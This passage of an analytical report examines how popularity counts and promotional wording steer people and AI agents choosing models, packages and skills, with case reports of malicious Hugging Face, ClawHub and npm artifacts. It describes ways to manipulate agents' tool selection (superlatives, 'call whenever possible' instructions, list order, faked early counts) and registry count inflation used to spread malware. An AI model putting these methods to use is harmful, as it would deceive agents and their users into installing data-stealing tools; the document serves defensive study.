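Now suppose that popularity is very hard to buy and only 0.1% of malicious tools reach the list. Then about one listed tool in 2,000 is malicious, a twentieth of the average rate. The list is reassuring whenever malicious tools are less likely than honest ones to reach it, which here means that fewer than 2% of malicious tools do. A visitor can't tell whether this is true of the registry, because the page looks the same either way.

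People's trust can also change the rate. When more users and agents choose from the list, a place on it brings an attacker more victims, so the attacker can afford to pay more for it. Honest publishers also gain from a place, but many can wait for an audience to grow, while an attacker may have only a few days before someone discovers the malicious code. An attacker can also avoid buying a place by taking over a tool that is already popular.

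### What can break a wrong cascade

Cascades are fragile, because a long run of imitation rests on very little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues showed in 1992 that a single piece of public information, even one slightly less reliable than one person's private hint, can be enough to make people use their own judgement again. They calculated that when private hints are 75% accurate, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time without such public information, 86% with an average of one public release per thousand people, and 98% with an average of ten.

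Their example of a possible reversal comes from a village in New Mexico, where a study followed 84 farmers after the introduction of a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as the old seed. The share of farmers growing it rose from none in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later because the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Every grower could judge the taste by eating the corn, but a password leak doesn't become public until someone investigates, and abandoning the tool after the theft doesn't undo it.

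A cascade's fragility also depends on people knowing how little evidence it contains. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues discusses models in which people wrongly treat earlier choices as independent. People in these models become more confident as the crowd grows, can end up almost certain of something false, and may even trust the crowd over expert opinion. A developer who treats a million downloads as a million separate judgements makes the same mistake. If this mistake is common, wrong beliefs about popular artifacts will be harder to overturn than the 1992 model implies.

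People who ignore the crowd help everyone else. *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) adds to the model "revealers", who act only on their own private information. Under the best policy in that paper, the person at position *t* is a revealer with probability *c*/*t*, for a fixed number *c*, and the chance of error then shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*. Independent checking can therefore become rarer as the crowd grows and still lead to the truth. Security researchers and cautious companies could act as revealers for AI tools if their checks can detect the danger. Others would also need to see their decisions, because an install count doesn't show that a company inspected a skill and rejected it.

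Cascades also need not form if some people receive very strong private evidence. Someone who finds code that steals passwords has nearly conclusive proof that a tool is malicious, though there is seldom equally strong proof that a tool is safe. Because evidence of malice can be this strong, a sufficiently thorough reader would always be ready to reject a tool that the crowd has adopted. But according to Bikhchandani and colleagues, people are no longer guaranteed to learn the truth eventually if every such check takes even a small minimum amount of effort, because they stop checking once the crowd seems reliable enough.

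A finer scale of choices can also reveal more than a plain yes or no. In one version of the survey's model, people pick a number between 0 and 1 to express how good they think something is. With 70% hints, going from three possible answers to five cuts the typical error of the crowd's final answer from 0.5 to below 0.2. With only three, everyone plays safe and picks the middle one, so nobody learns anything from other people's choices. A download offers only two options, so detailed ratings could do better, though only for qualities that the raters have some way to judge.

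People can settle on the worse option even when everyone sees how earlier choices turned out. The survey gives an example with two options. The first turns out to be worth 1 to everyone who takes it. The second would have been worth 2, but nobody tries it because it might also have meant a loss of 2. In the same way, a useful tool can keep people from trying a more useful one. With safety, most users never even see how safe their own choice turned out to be.

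### How closely registries fit the model

Registries meet only some of the assumptions behind these results, and some of the differences make a count less informative than it is in the model.

| Assumption in the basic cascade model | On a registry |
|---|---|
| People choose in turn and can see earlier choices | Largely true, though visitors see a total and not the order of choices |
| Each recorded adoption is one person's decision | Often false, because of automated builds, mirrors and fakes |
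| Each person has independent evidence about what matters | Plausible for usefulness, doubtful for hidden dangers |
| Evidence costs nothing | False for any serious security check |
| Refusals are as visible as adoptions | False |
| People don't see how earlier choices turned out | Mostly true for safety, less so for usefulness |
| People care only about making the right choice | Partly true, since they also want tools that work with what others use |

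In 1992, Bikhchandani and colleagues noted that people in their model don't need the whole history of choices, because the number of adoptions minus the number of refusals gives them the same information. A registry shows only the adoptions, so its users can't calculate that difference. Ten thousand downloads could mean that nearly everyone who examined a package took it, or that ninety thousand others examined it and decided not to use it.

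Guarino, Harmgart and Huck (2011), in *Aggregate information cascades*, analysed this situation for people who see how many others have adopted something but don't know how many people chose before them. Only cascades of adoption can then arise. If everyone who saw a count of zero declined, the count would stay at zero whether the product was good or bad. A zero would then not be evidence against the product, and people with good hints would have no reason to decline. In a large enough population, a cascade of adoption is certain to start whether the product is good or bad. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck have since studied this setting in the laboratory, in *Social learning with partial and aggregate information*.

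Unlike the people in that model, visitors to a registry can often see when an artifact first appeared. The 2021 survey describes work by Herrera and Hörner in which people have some idea how late they arrived. A low count can then start a cascade of refusals, because people who arrive late infer that many others looked and declined. By the same logic, 500 downloads are a worse sign for a three-year-old package than for one published last week. A visitor still can't tell whether the others declined because of a danger, a missing feature or a dull description.

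People also herd for a separate reason, which is that they want to use what others use. A programmer may choose the most popular package because it has more tutorials or because colleagues already know it. That choice can be sensible, but it provides no evidence about safety. The two motives are hard to separate in download records. The best attempt in the survey is a study by Duan, Gu and Whinston of free software on the download site CNET. They found that downloads fell steeply from one place in the popularity ranking to the next, and their evidence favoured informational cascades over several other explanations. If they are right, many people downloaded programs because of their ranking, and a later visitor who treated those downloads as independent endorsements would be counting the same early choices repeatedly.

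## Experiments: people and AI agents shown popularity counts

In the CNET study mentioned above, *Informational cascades and software adoption on the Internet*, Duan, Gu and Whinston also found that users' reviews increased downloads of lower-ranked programs but had no effect on downloads of the most popular one. A cascade would produce this pattern, but people may also ignore the reviews of a top-ranked program because they already know it. An experiment that changes only the displayed count can distinguish between these explanations.

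### Music Lab

*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. On a website called Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine "worlds". In the independent world, visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. In the other eight, they also saw how many earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count started at zero. All the worlds had the same songs and similar visitors, so only chance and the displayed counts could make their results differ.

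Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice. The first time, each visitor saw the songs in a grid in random order, so the influence was weaker because the count was the only sign of a song's popularity. The second time, visitors to the eight influence worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, as on many registries. Each run had about 700 people in each influence world and about 1,400 in the independent one.

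Displaying the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so. Salganik and colleagues measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all songs have equal shares of the downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues reanalysed the data in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) to compare people with AI agents. They calculated that the counts raised the coefficient by 0.15 under weak influence and 0.31 under strong influence.

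The counts also made it harder to predict which songs would succeed. Salganik and colleagues measured this by comparing each song's share of downloads between every pair of influence worlds and averaging the differences. For example, a song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another has a difference of 8 percentage points. They made the same comparison between random halves of the independent world, where only chance could produce a difference. The influence worlds differed more from one another than the random halves did, and they differed most when the site ranked the songs.

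A song's share in the independent world measures how much this audience liked it when listeners couldn't follow one another's choices. According to Hashemi and colleagues, the correlation between that share and the song's share in the influence worlds was 0.74 under weak influence and 0.56 under strong influence. Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Someone browsing a registry, like a visitor to a single world, sees only one ranking and can't know how differently it might have turned out.

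Music Lab's counts were also cleaner than most registries'. Each visitor could add only one to a song's displayed count, however many times they downloaded it, and Salganik and colleagues excluded people who had come on a band's recommendation. The herding therefore arose without the automated builds or fake downloads that can inflate a registry's counts.

Human herds can recover from a bad start. In *Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt describes how a better option can take the lead even if many people choose the popular one. If enough others choose the better option, they give later people a reason to do the same. Hashemi and colleagues looked for this pattern in Music Lab by comparing the earlier and later halves of each world's downloads. In 15 of the 16 influence worlds, the later half agreed more closely with the independent ranking. The average rank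 correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence.

The Music Lab results give little reason to expect a registry's ranking to correct itself on safety, because Music Lab's visitors could judge a song by listening to it, while users can seldom judge a tool's safety by using it.

### False counts and planted votes

The misleading counts in Music Lab's first two runs arose by accident, but Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, created them deliberately by inverting the true popularity ranking and showing it to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real, because people downloaded the songs that seemed popular. The very best songs eventually recovered. The false counts also weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and they reduced total downloads, perhaps because visitors tried the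 songs at the top, disliked them and left.

Smaller interventions have influenced people on other sites. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) added a single positive vote to randomly chosen comments on a social news site, and later readers rated those comments more favourably. In field experiments on Kickstarter, Epinions, Wikipedia and Change.org, van de Rijt and colleagues (2014) gave small early endorsements to randomly chosen projects and people, which went on to do better than those not chosen.

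The experiment most similar to a software registry was by Hanson and Putler (1996). They raised the displayed download counts of real programs on an online service and found that more people then downloaded those programs. Those users had less other information than developers have now, when they can check a project's documentation, recent changes and open bug reports. There is also reason to doubt that technical audiences respond the same way, because the votes that Muchnik and colleagues planted had no effect on comments about IT.

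### Bought stars on real packages

Two recent field experiments tested whether popularity counts influence developers and found no effect. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, identified 622 Python packages that had appeared on PyPI in the last week of April 2023 and had a public GitHub page. They asked people they knew to star 100 randomly chosen packages, and bought another 50 stars for each of 25 of those. The 75 packages starred only by acquaintances had a median of 19 more stars than the untreated packages, and the 25 with bought stars had 69 more.

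A month later, and at four more checks over the following months, the median number of downloads did not differ measurably between the three groups. The extra stars also did not lead to more code contributions, bug reports or copies of the project.

In the second experiment, Shen and Sood used a script to download a random fifth of 23,916 packages 100 times each, in a way that the official logs counted as human downloads. This raised the median count from about 20 to 100. Other people's downloads did not rise in response over the next three months.

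The second result may have occurred because few developers saw the download counts. PyPI's own pages do not show them, so a developer would have had to look them up on another site. This makes the experiment weak evidence about people who do see a count, such as visitors to Hugging Face or ClawHub.

Developers could see the stars in the first experiment, but even the packages with bought stars gained fewer than 100. Vercel, in its search skill, tells agents to be sceptical below that level. Shen and Sood kept the numbers low for ethical reasons, because they were misleading real users, and they note that commercial campaigns buy far more stars and keep adding them. Their experiments could also have missed small effects. The second could reliably detect an increase in average downloads only if it was about 83% or more. An attacker may need only one large company to install a malicious package,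 and no experiment of this size would detect that.

Shen and Sood suggest that developers are harder to sway than music listeners because a bad package can break their software, so they have reason to look further. Developers may also have learned that stars are easy to get. Both explanations are plausible and fit the lack of an effect on comments about IT. Still, most developers in Borges and Valente's survey said they considered stars. The two findings are compatible if developers use stars to make a shortlist, because an obscure package with 69 stars still wouldn't make the cut.

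### The Music Lab design with AI agents

Careful developers are less of a safeguard when an AI agent picks the package. Hashemi and colleagues tested whether AI agents herd by repeating the Music Lab design with 168,480 agents run on 13 language models. Each agent was a fresh run of one model with an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend, if any. Each recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn. Because the songs were new, no model could have learned from its training data which were popular.

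Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents and sixteen influence worlds of 720 agents each. Eight of the influence worlds again used the weak form of influence, in which agents saw the counts next to titles listed in random order. In the other eight, agents saw the counts with the most recommended titles listed first.

Hashemi and colleagues used two main measures. The first, divergence, compares each song's share of recommendations in an influence world, *p*, with its share in the independent world, *q*, and adds up the results over all 48 songs:

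divergence = sum of *p* × log(*p* / *q*)

Divergence is zero when the two sets of shares are identical, and it grows more than proportionally as they move apart. Suppose there are only two songs and independent agents split evenly between them. If agents who see counts split 60 to 40, the divergence is 0.020. If they split 80 to 20, the shares have moved three times as far, but the divergence is 0.193, nearly ten times as much.

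The second measure is unpredictability, the average difference in a song's share between parallel worlds, which Salganik and colleagues also used. Divergence is high but unpredictability is low when the counts push every world towards the same few songs. Both are high when small chance differences early on send each world towards different songs.

All 13 models herded, and their average divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and about four times under strong influence. As the two-song example suggests, a divergence nine times as large doesn't mean that the shares moved nine times as far. The models varied widely. GPT-5 came close to the human level under strong influence, while the divergence of the small model Gemma 3 4B was more than eight times that of GPT-5 or people.

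The five reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were on average only slightly more unpredictable than people. The other eight were more than twice as unpredictable. Under strong influence, three reasoning models (GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6) were slightly more predictable than people.

Early agents had an outsized effect on later ones. Hashemi and colleagues correlated each song's share among the first 30 agents in a world with its share among all later agents in that world. They also correlated its overall share with its share in the independent world. The table gives these correlations under strong influence. A perfect correlation would be 1.

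| Population | Match with independent choices | Match with the first 30 choosers |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.557 | 0.723 |
| GPT-5 | 0.815 | 0.889 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.779 | 0.858 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 0.689 | 0.882 |
| Average of eight other models | 0.336 | 0.932 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.118 | 0.998 |

In a Gemma 3 4B world, the first 30 agents' choices almost completely determined the ranking, regardless of what independent agents would have preferred. Those early choices were genuine, but on a registry where similar agents did the choosing, a publisher who could fake the first few dozen choices might not need to fake the rest.

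Among people, early visitors mattered much less when the site didn't rank the songs. In this weak-influence condition, the first 30 visitors' choices had a correlation of 0.316 with later choices, compared with 0.740 for choices in the independent world. For 12 of the 13 models, early agents' choices were still a better guide to later choices than the independent world's were. A registry that kept its counts but stopped sorting by them might therefore help human visitors more than it helped agents.

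The agents' worlds also did not tend to recover as the human ones did. In the second half, some moved back towards the independent ranking and others further away, and under strong influence the average change was close to zero. A longer run might have shown a recovery, but each world had 720 agents, the same as the number of people in Music Lab, where 15 of 16 worlds had already begun to recover.

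More capable models tended to herd less. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's divergence with its score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other abilities. The rank correlation was -0.85 under strong influence and -0.55 under weak influence, though the latter fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers expect herding on simple tasks like this one to decline as models improve, but models that herded less did not necessarily recover better from a bad start. Capability itself may not be the cause, because the models also differed in size, training and much else.

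The gap between agents and people is harder to interpret because the two groups had different tasks. People listened to songs and chose what to keep for themselves, while agents read lyrics and chose what to recommend to others, a decision in which popularity might reasonably count for more. Agents also had to pick exactly four songs, at a stage when they had little information except titles and counts. When Hashemi and colleagues let them pick 12, herding declined, though the main patterns remained. The researchers treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people.

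The gap may be even larger than it looks, because some of the apparent human herding under strong influence was probably a preference for songs near the top of the page. People in Music Lab tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when the order was random, while most of the models hardly did.

There is also no correct choice of song, so a group that settles on an odd favourite does no harm. These experiments can show how easily a popularity count replaces independent judgement, but not how often agents would choose a dangerous tool because it is popular.

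### How agents choose between tools

An agent with several suitable tools usually chooses among them by reading the names and descriptions their publishers wrote. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested how much the wording affects this choice. In each trial, a model received a request and two tools that could serve it, and had to call exactly one. The two descriptions differed in only one way, such as an added sentence of praise. Wang ran every trial with the tools in both orders so that list position would not distort the results.

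Wang's main study was preregistered and used two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. One kind of praise was a claim of popularity, for example that a weather tool was popular among agent developers. It contained no number and nothing the model could check. The table shows how many percentage points each change added to a tool's share of the choices.

| Change to one of the two tools | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
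|---|---|---|
| Claim of popularity | +18 | +16 |
| Superlative, such as "world-class" | +31 | +39 |
| Claim that experts recommend it | +7 | +24 |
| Promise of delighted users | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| A checkable specification | +28 | +40 |
| First place in the list instead of second | +72 | +72 |

Claiming that a tool was popular raised its share of GPT-5.4-nano's choices from about 53% to 71%. Stating a checkable fact, such as how often a weather model updates, did no better than calling the tool world-class. Being listed first had the largest effect, when the two descriptions were identical.

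The result for popularity on its own needs confirmation. Wang set aside three kinds of task and ran them only after settling the analysis. On those tasks, all four kinds of praise together still worked, adding 35 points for GPT-5.4-nano and 31 for GPT-5.4-mini, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. This test was too small to reliably detect effects below 16 to 26 points, so it neither confirms nor rules out an effect of 16 to 18 points. The main results are also provisional until independent raters have checked that none of the phrases makes a verifiable claim.

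Wang's 72-point effect of order comes from pairs of tools with identical descriptions, which gave the model nothing else to choose by. Hashemi and colleagues found that a song's place in the list had little effect on most models' choices, but those models could compare different titles with their assigned taste in music. Similarly, when one of Wang's two tools covered only the wrong country, GPT-5.4-nano chose the other regardless of order.

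In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested numerical popularity claims. For each of 258 requests from a standard test of tool use, they gave the model two identical tools and edited the description of one. When the edited description claimed over 1,000 GitHub stars, GPT-4.1 used that tool correctly in 59% of trials and the original in 50%. These figures add up to more than 100% because a model could use both tools. The claim had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

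The size of the claimed star count had little effect on GPT-4.1. Claims of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 stars made it use the edited tool 1.18, 1.11 and 1.16 times as often as the original. Claims about the number of users had a slightly larger effect, but claiming ten million users worked no better than claiming ten thousand. If GPT-4.1 had treated the counts as evidence, a count a hundred times larger should have had more effect, so it seems to have responded to the presence of a popularity claim instead.

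Stronger wording increased a tool's use far more than star counts did. Calling a tool the most effective one for its purpose and saying that the model should call it whenever possible made both models use it more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits, including a claim that over 100,000 people trusted the tool, raised this to more than 11 times.

Reasoning models' lower rate of herding in the song experiment may not carry over to tool descriptions. In Faghih and colleagues' wider comparison of ten models, the reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to an instruction to call a tool whenever possible. It used tools with that wording over 17 times as often as their competitors. It also correctly used a tool that claimed 100,000 users in 59% of trials, against 27% for the original.

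### When praise beats a real difference

In most of these trials, either tool would have done the job, so following the praise did no harm. Wang also built pairs in which the praised tool was worse. Neither model ever chose the worse tool when its fault was the wrong region or language, but praise could make them choose it more often when the fault was a number. GPT-5.4-nano chose a tool with too small a limit in 16% of trials without praise and in 51% with all four kinds of praise. GPT-5.4-mini's rate rose from 0% to 21%, on only two kinds of task.

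One such task required a tool that could handle a 300-megabyte file, and the two tools available had limits of 5 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. GPT-5.4-nano chose the tool with the smaller limit half the time without praise and 80% of the time with praise. It did better when the limit and the request used the same unit and were far apart, as with a tool that could email only 3 people when the user wanted to reach 120. Even then, praise led it to the wrong tool in 20% of trials.

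In another set of pairs, the choice was closer to a safety decision. The praised tool asked for access to the user's location and contacts, which the task did not need, and according to its description, it shared location data with partners. Praise raised the share of times GPT-5.4-nano chose this tool by only 3 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini never chose it.

This is encouraging for dangers that a publisher admits to. But here the tool's description disclosed its data sharing, and the user said in the request that no personal data was necessary. A malicious publisher would leave out the data sharing, and users seldom think to say that personal data isn't needed. The agent would then see two ordinary descriptions, one of them with praise, and praise had its largest effect in that situation.

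### Labels, warnings and listings

Wang tried several remedies in an earlier, exploratory study with five models. The promotional descriptions were longer than the neutral ones and hinted at extra abilities, so the direction of the results is more reliable than their size. Without any remedy, all five models preferred the promotional description. Adding a "Sponsored" label lowered its share of choices by 26 to 34 points for four models and by 3 points for DeepSeek-V3, but four of the five still chose it more than half the time. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools came from commercial partners had a detectable effect only on Claude Sonnet 4.6, lowering the share by 12 points.

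Given two neutral descriptions, Claude chose the second tool 79% of the time, while the other models strongly preferred the first. No single kind of praise changed its choices much, and a claim of popularity added only 1 point. When Wang placed one promoted tool among five, Claude picked it in 47% of trials, while the three other models in that test picked it every time. Random choice would have given 20%, so promotion still influenced Claude, though less than it influenced the others.

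Claude picked a promoted tool with the wrong coverage in 18% of trials, a mistake that the other models in that test never made. An agent's developer therefore can't assume that a model that resists praise has better judgement. No single list position suits every agent either, since a publisher would want second place for Claude and first for GPT-5.4.

Warnings can have a drawback even when they work. Hashemi and colleagues cite tests by Hussain and Nielbo on 23 models, in which methods for making a model resist mistaken peers generally also made it less willing to accept correct ones. An agent that ignored every sign of what others chose would avoid false praise, but it would also miss real warnings from other users.

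Wang had more success changing how the listing presents a tool. One format put limits such as the maximum file size in separate fields instead of in a paragraph. GPT-5.4-nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials when the listings were in ordinary prose and praise appeared next to an inadequate tool. Fields without sales text raised that to 88%. The model chose the capable tool in 84% of trials when the prose contained no praise, so the fields helped mainly by weakening the effect of praise. Restoring the sales text alongside the fields lowered the figure from 88% to 75%. GPT-5.4-mini benefited from the fields only when the sales text was removed.

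Based on these results, Wang recommends that registries show abilities and limits in fixed fields, keep sales text away from the agent until it has chosen a tool, and randomise the order of tools. Nobody has yet tested the three together in a working registry. The fields would also need checking, since publishers can lie in them as easily as in sales text.

Publishers are unlikely to give up praise by themselves. Suppose two equivalent tools would each get half of all calls. For GPT-5.4-nano, all four kinds of praise together multiplied a tool's odds of selection by about 23. If only one publisher added praise, its tool would get 23 of every 24 calls, or 96%, and the rival's would get 4%. Adding praise therefore gains a publisher 46 percentage points whether or not the rival adds it too. If both add it, they split the calls evenly again, but the incentive disappears only when the registry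 removes the text.

Download counts raise a further problem for this plan. A registry could easily list the count as another fixed field, because the number comes from its own servers and not from the publisher's description. The publisher could no longer make up the number but could still inflate it with scripted downloads, and the agent would see it alongside more trustworthy facts.

Faghih and colleagues propose giving agents a record of how each tool has behaved in past use, which a trusted third party or a decentralised system would collect from other agents. An agent would learn more from this record than from the publisher's claims if the record covered results, such as whether the tool worked as described. But the song experiment suggests that a record mainly of how many agents had chosen each tool could start the same kind of cascade.

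### Agents and real counts

No published experiment seems to show agents real packages or skills and vary only their star or download counts. Shen and Sood proposed one in March 2026, partly because it would not mislead any users. Wang's phrases contain no counts, and Faghih and colleagues put counts in the publisher's own description, where a model has good reason to discount them. A count from the registry itself might influence an agent more, particularly if the agent's instructions set a minimum count for installation.

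Other experiments have shown agents live counts, but on social media posts. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?*, Peng, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated 558 users of the Chinese network Weibo with a small Qwen model. The agents saw how many likes and reshares each post had before deciding whether to respond. How strongly they reacted to the counts depended on how many posts they saw and on what their instructions described as normal behaviour. But the counts developed naturally instead of being set at random, so an appealing post could gather likes early and late without any herding. Hashemi and colleagues also report that when Wu and colleagues set popularity in advance on a simulated question-and-answer site, the agents' choices shifted towards the options that seemed popular.

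The case reports in the next section include agents that installed a promoted skill, though a single incident can't show whether they would have installed it without the promotion. A proper test would give a coding agent two packages that do the same job, one with a flaw the agent could find by reading the code. The experimenter would vary which package had the higher popularity count and record which one the agent chose and whether it opened the code first. Recording whether it opened the code matters because a high count could do harm by leading an agent to skip a check it would otherwise have made.

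## Case reports: malicious models and tools with high counts

Registries have listed malicious models and tools with high download counts. In some cases the publisher had faked the count. In others the publisher used a well-known company's name, or an attacker changed a tool that people had good reason to use. Several cases involved two of these methods.

### A copied OpenAI model on Hugging Face

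On 7 May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found malware in Open-OSS/privacy-filter, a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the publisher had copied OpenAI's model card (the page that documents a model) almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's PDF. The copy differed only in telling users to run a script that came with the model.

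The script first ran a fake model-loading step and then fetched malware from another site, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing anything on Hugging Face. On Windows, the malware stole browser passwords, login cookies, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets, and took screenshots. On Linux and macOS, the attack failed without showing an error.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts behind the likes had names that fit one of two patterns. Of these, 504 consisted of a first name, a last name and some digits, and 153 of an adjective, a noun and some digits. Real people do choose such names, but a genuine group of 667 users would be unlikely to include so many. These were probably Sybil accounts, meaning many accounts run by one party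 that poses as many people. Because recent likes drive the trending list, a few hundred likes may have been enough to put the repository in first place.

HiddenLayer judged that the numbers were "almost certainly artificially inflated". Scripts probably made most of the 244,000 downloads, and people who downloaded the files without running anything were not infected, so the download count does not measure the number of victims. HiddenLayer does not estimate how many people ran the malware, and nobody else seems to have an estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeated the warning about inflation. HiddenLayer's own opening summary mentions "over 200k downloads" without the warning, so someone who read only the summary could easily be misled.

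Some of the accounts that liked the repository also followed another account, which had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical script on 24 April. The six repositories had names that imitated those of sought-after models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. HiddenLayer does not report how many downloads they had. If few people had downloaded them, that would be some evidence of how much the faked popularity contributed.

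### Two demonstrations on ClawHub

In January 2026 Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, showed that anyone could inflate a download count on ClawHub. He published a skill called "What Would Elon Do", which promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill actually displayed a message telling users they had been hacked "harmlessly". O'Reilly then used a script to add 4,000 downloads to its count.

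He told The Stack that the counter didn't limit the rate of requests or check for repeated downloads by the same person. He also said that ClawHub's design encouraged users to sort skills by popularity. Developers in seven countries downloaded the skill before he ended the experiment.

MITRE (2026), an American non-profit research organisation, included the demonstration in its review of attacks on OpenClaw. Its summary repeats the download total that O'Reilly faked, describing the skill as "achieving 4,000+ downloads within a single hour", which sounds as if thousands of people downloaded it. Neither The Stack nor 404 Media gives the number of real downloads.

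By March, ClawHub's normal download route had the checks that O'Reilly had found missing. It limited how many requests each user or internet address could make, and it counted repeated downloads of a skill at most once an hour. But in *Hijacking trust*, researchers at the security company Silverfort describe finding a second function that also raised the count. The developers had apparently meant it for internal use but left it open to the public. It had no authentication, rate limit or removal of duplicates, so anyone could use it to bypass the checks on the normal route.

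To test the effect, Silverfort published a skill that managed Outlook email and calendars but also sent its researchers each user's name and the computer's domain name. The researchers requested more than 20,000 downloads through the unprotected function, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category. Over six days it ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies.

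Those 3,900 executions could have come from just 65 users, if each user's agent ran the skill ten times a day. Even so, real people had installed a skill that started with no downloads and no reputation. Silverfort reported the flaw on 16 March, and ClawHub fixed it in under 24 hours.

When Silverfort's researchers asked their OpenClaw agent for a skill to manage email and calendar tasks, it also chose theirs, citing the skill's high score. ClawHub's search calculated this score partly from downloads, so a faked count could influence an agent that never looked at the count. But Silverfort describes only one such choice and does not report what the agent would have picked before the researchers inflated the download count.

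It is also unclear why people installed the skill, because Silverfort had no second copy with an uninflated count for comparison. Users may have trusted the number or simply taken the first search result. The installations don't contradict Shen and Sood's null result for bought stars, because Silverfort's inflation was far larger and moved its skill to the top of the search results.

### Malicious skills among the most downloaded

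Criminals were using ClawHub at the same time. Writing for the password-manager company 1Password on 2 February, Meller (2026) reported in *From magic to malware* that the site's most downloaded skill was a "Twitter" skill that delivered malware. Its instructions included installing a component that the skill supposedly needed. Meller submitted the resulting program to VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, and it was identified as malware that steals data from Macs. Meller did not investigate whether the skill's downloads were genuine.

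OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes a larger campaign that began in late January. It counts 386 malicious skills, many of them posing as tools for trading cryptocurrency, though its own list marks a few of the skills from these publishers as harmless. One account published 354 skills and had almost 7,000 downloads in total, with some of its skills among the most downloaded on ClawHub. That is an average of only about 20 downloads per skill. The account uploaded many near-identical copies, and some kinds did much better than others:

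| Kind of skill, by name | Copies found | Total downloads | Average per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| clawhub | over 30 | over 3,000 | about 100 |
| yahoo-finance | over 26 | over 1,000 | about 40 |
| auto-updater | over 31 | over 500 | about 16 |
| polymarket | over 43 | over 500 | about 12 |
| youtube | over 60 | over 400 | about 7 |

The averages are rough because the other figures are minimums. But the skills named after the registry did best, which suggests that a familiar name helped. ClawHub was also a new site with fewer than 3,000 skills, so a skill probably didn't need many downloads to rank near the top.

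Nobody established how many of these downloads came from people, and O'Reilly had just shown how easily anyone could raise a count. OpenSourceMalware also found that one of the publishers had starred another's projects.

OpenSourceMalware reports that many of the malicious instructions appeared in plain text in the first paragraph of the skill's main file, and that its researchers found one within minutes of starting to look. Yet skills with such obvious warning signs were among the most downloaded, so either few people had read the instructions or readers' warnings had not reached anyone.

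The problem continued into March. *Anatomy of a Deception* (Cohen, 2026) describes a malicious skill called omnicogg, which offered a single connection to services such as Reddit, Spotify and GitHub. It showed over 5,000 downloads after 19 days, and several scanners had missed the malware. The skill fetched its malware from the same internet address as the skills OpenSourceMalware reported a month earlier, so the same group may have made it.

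The 5,000 downloads may not show how far the skill had spread, although Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, treats them as a sign of it. Ten days later, Silverfort reported that the download counter was unprotected. If the flaw already existed when omnicogg appeared, its publisher could have faked all of the downloads.

### An impostor that turned malicious: postmark-mcp

Postmark is a company that sends email for other businesses' software. It had published the code for its official MCP server, which lets AI assistants send email, on GitHub but not on npm. In September 2025, someone else put the server on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Postmark said in a security alert that it had nothing to do with this package.

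According to the security company Koi, the publisher had copied Postmark's code and, in version 1.0.16, added one line that sent a hidden copy of every email to an address the publisher controlled. The emails still reached the right people, so neither users nor their AI assistants had any reason to notice. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities and malicious packages, confirms that the package became malicious in that version.

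The package had almost no history when it turned malicious. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the publisher uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September, so the fifteen harmless versions spanned only about two days. Koi nevertheless presents the case as a betrayal of trust that users had built up over time. It stresses that fifteen versions had worked perfectly and warns that such a tool can be legitimate for months before it changes. Publishers can easily release many versions in a short time, so a high version count can make a package look more established than it is.

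Koi also estimated that about 300 organisations were affected, assuming that 20% of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use. It called this a guess, and the figure may be too high because the package had only 1,643 downloads in all. With at least 16 versions, that is an average of at most about 100 downloads per version, and many of those could have come from mirrors and bots. Koi does not identify any victims, but a single affected business could have lost customer data, invoices and password-reset emails.

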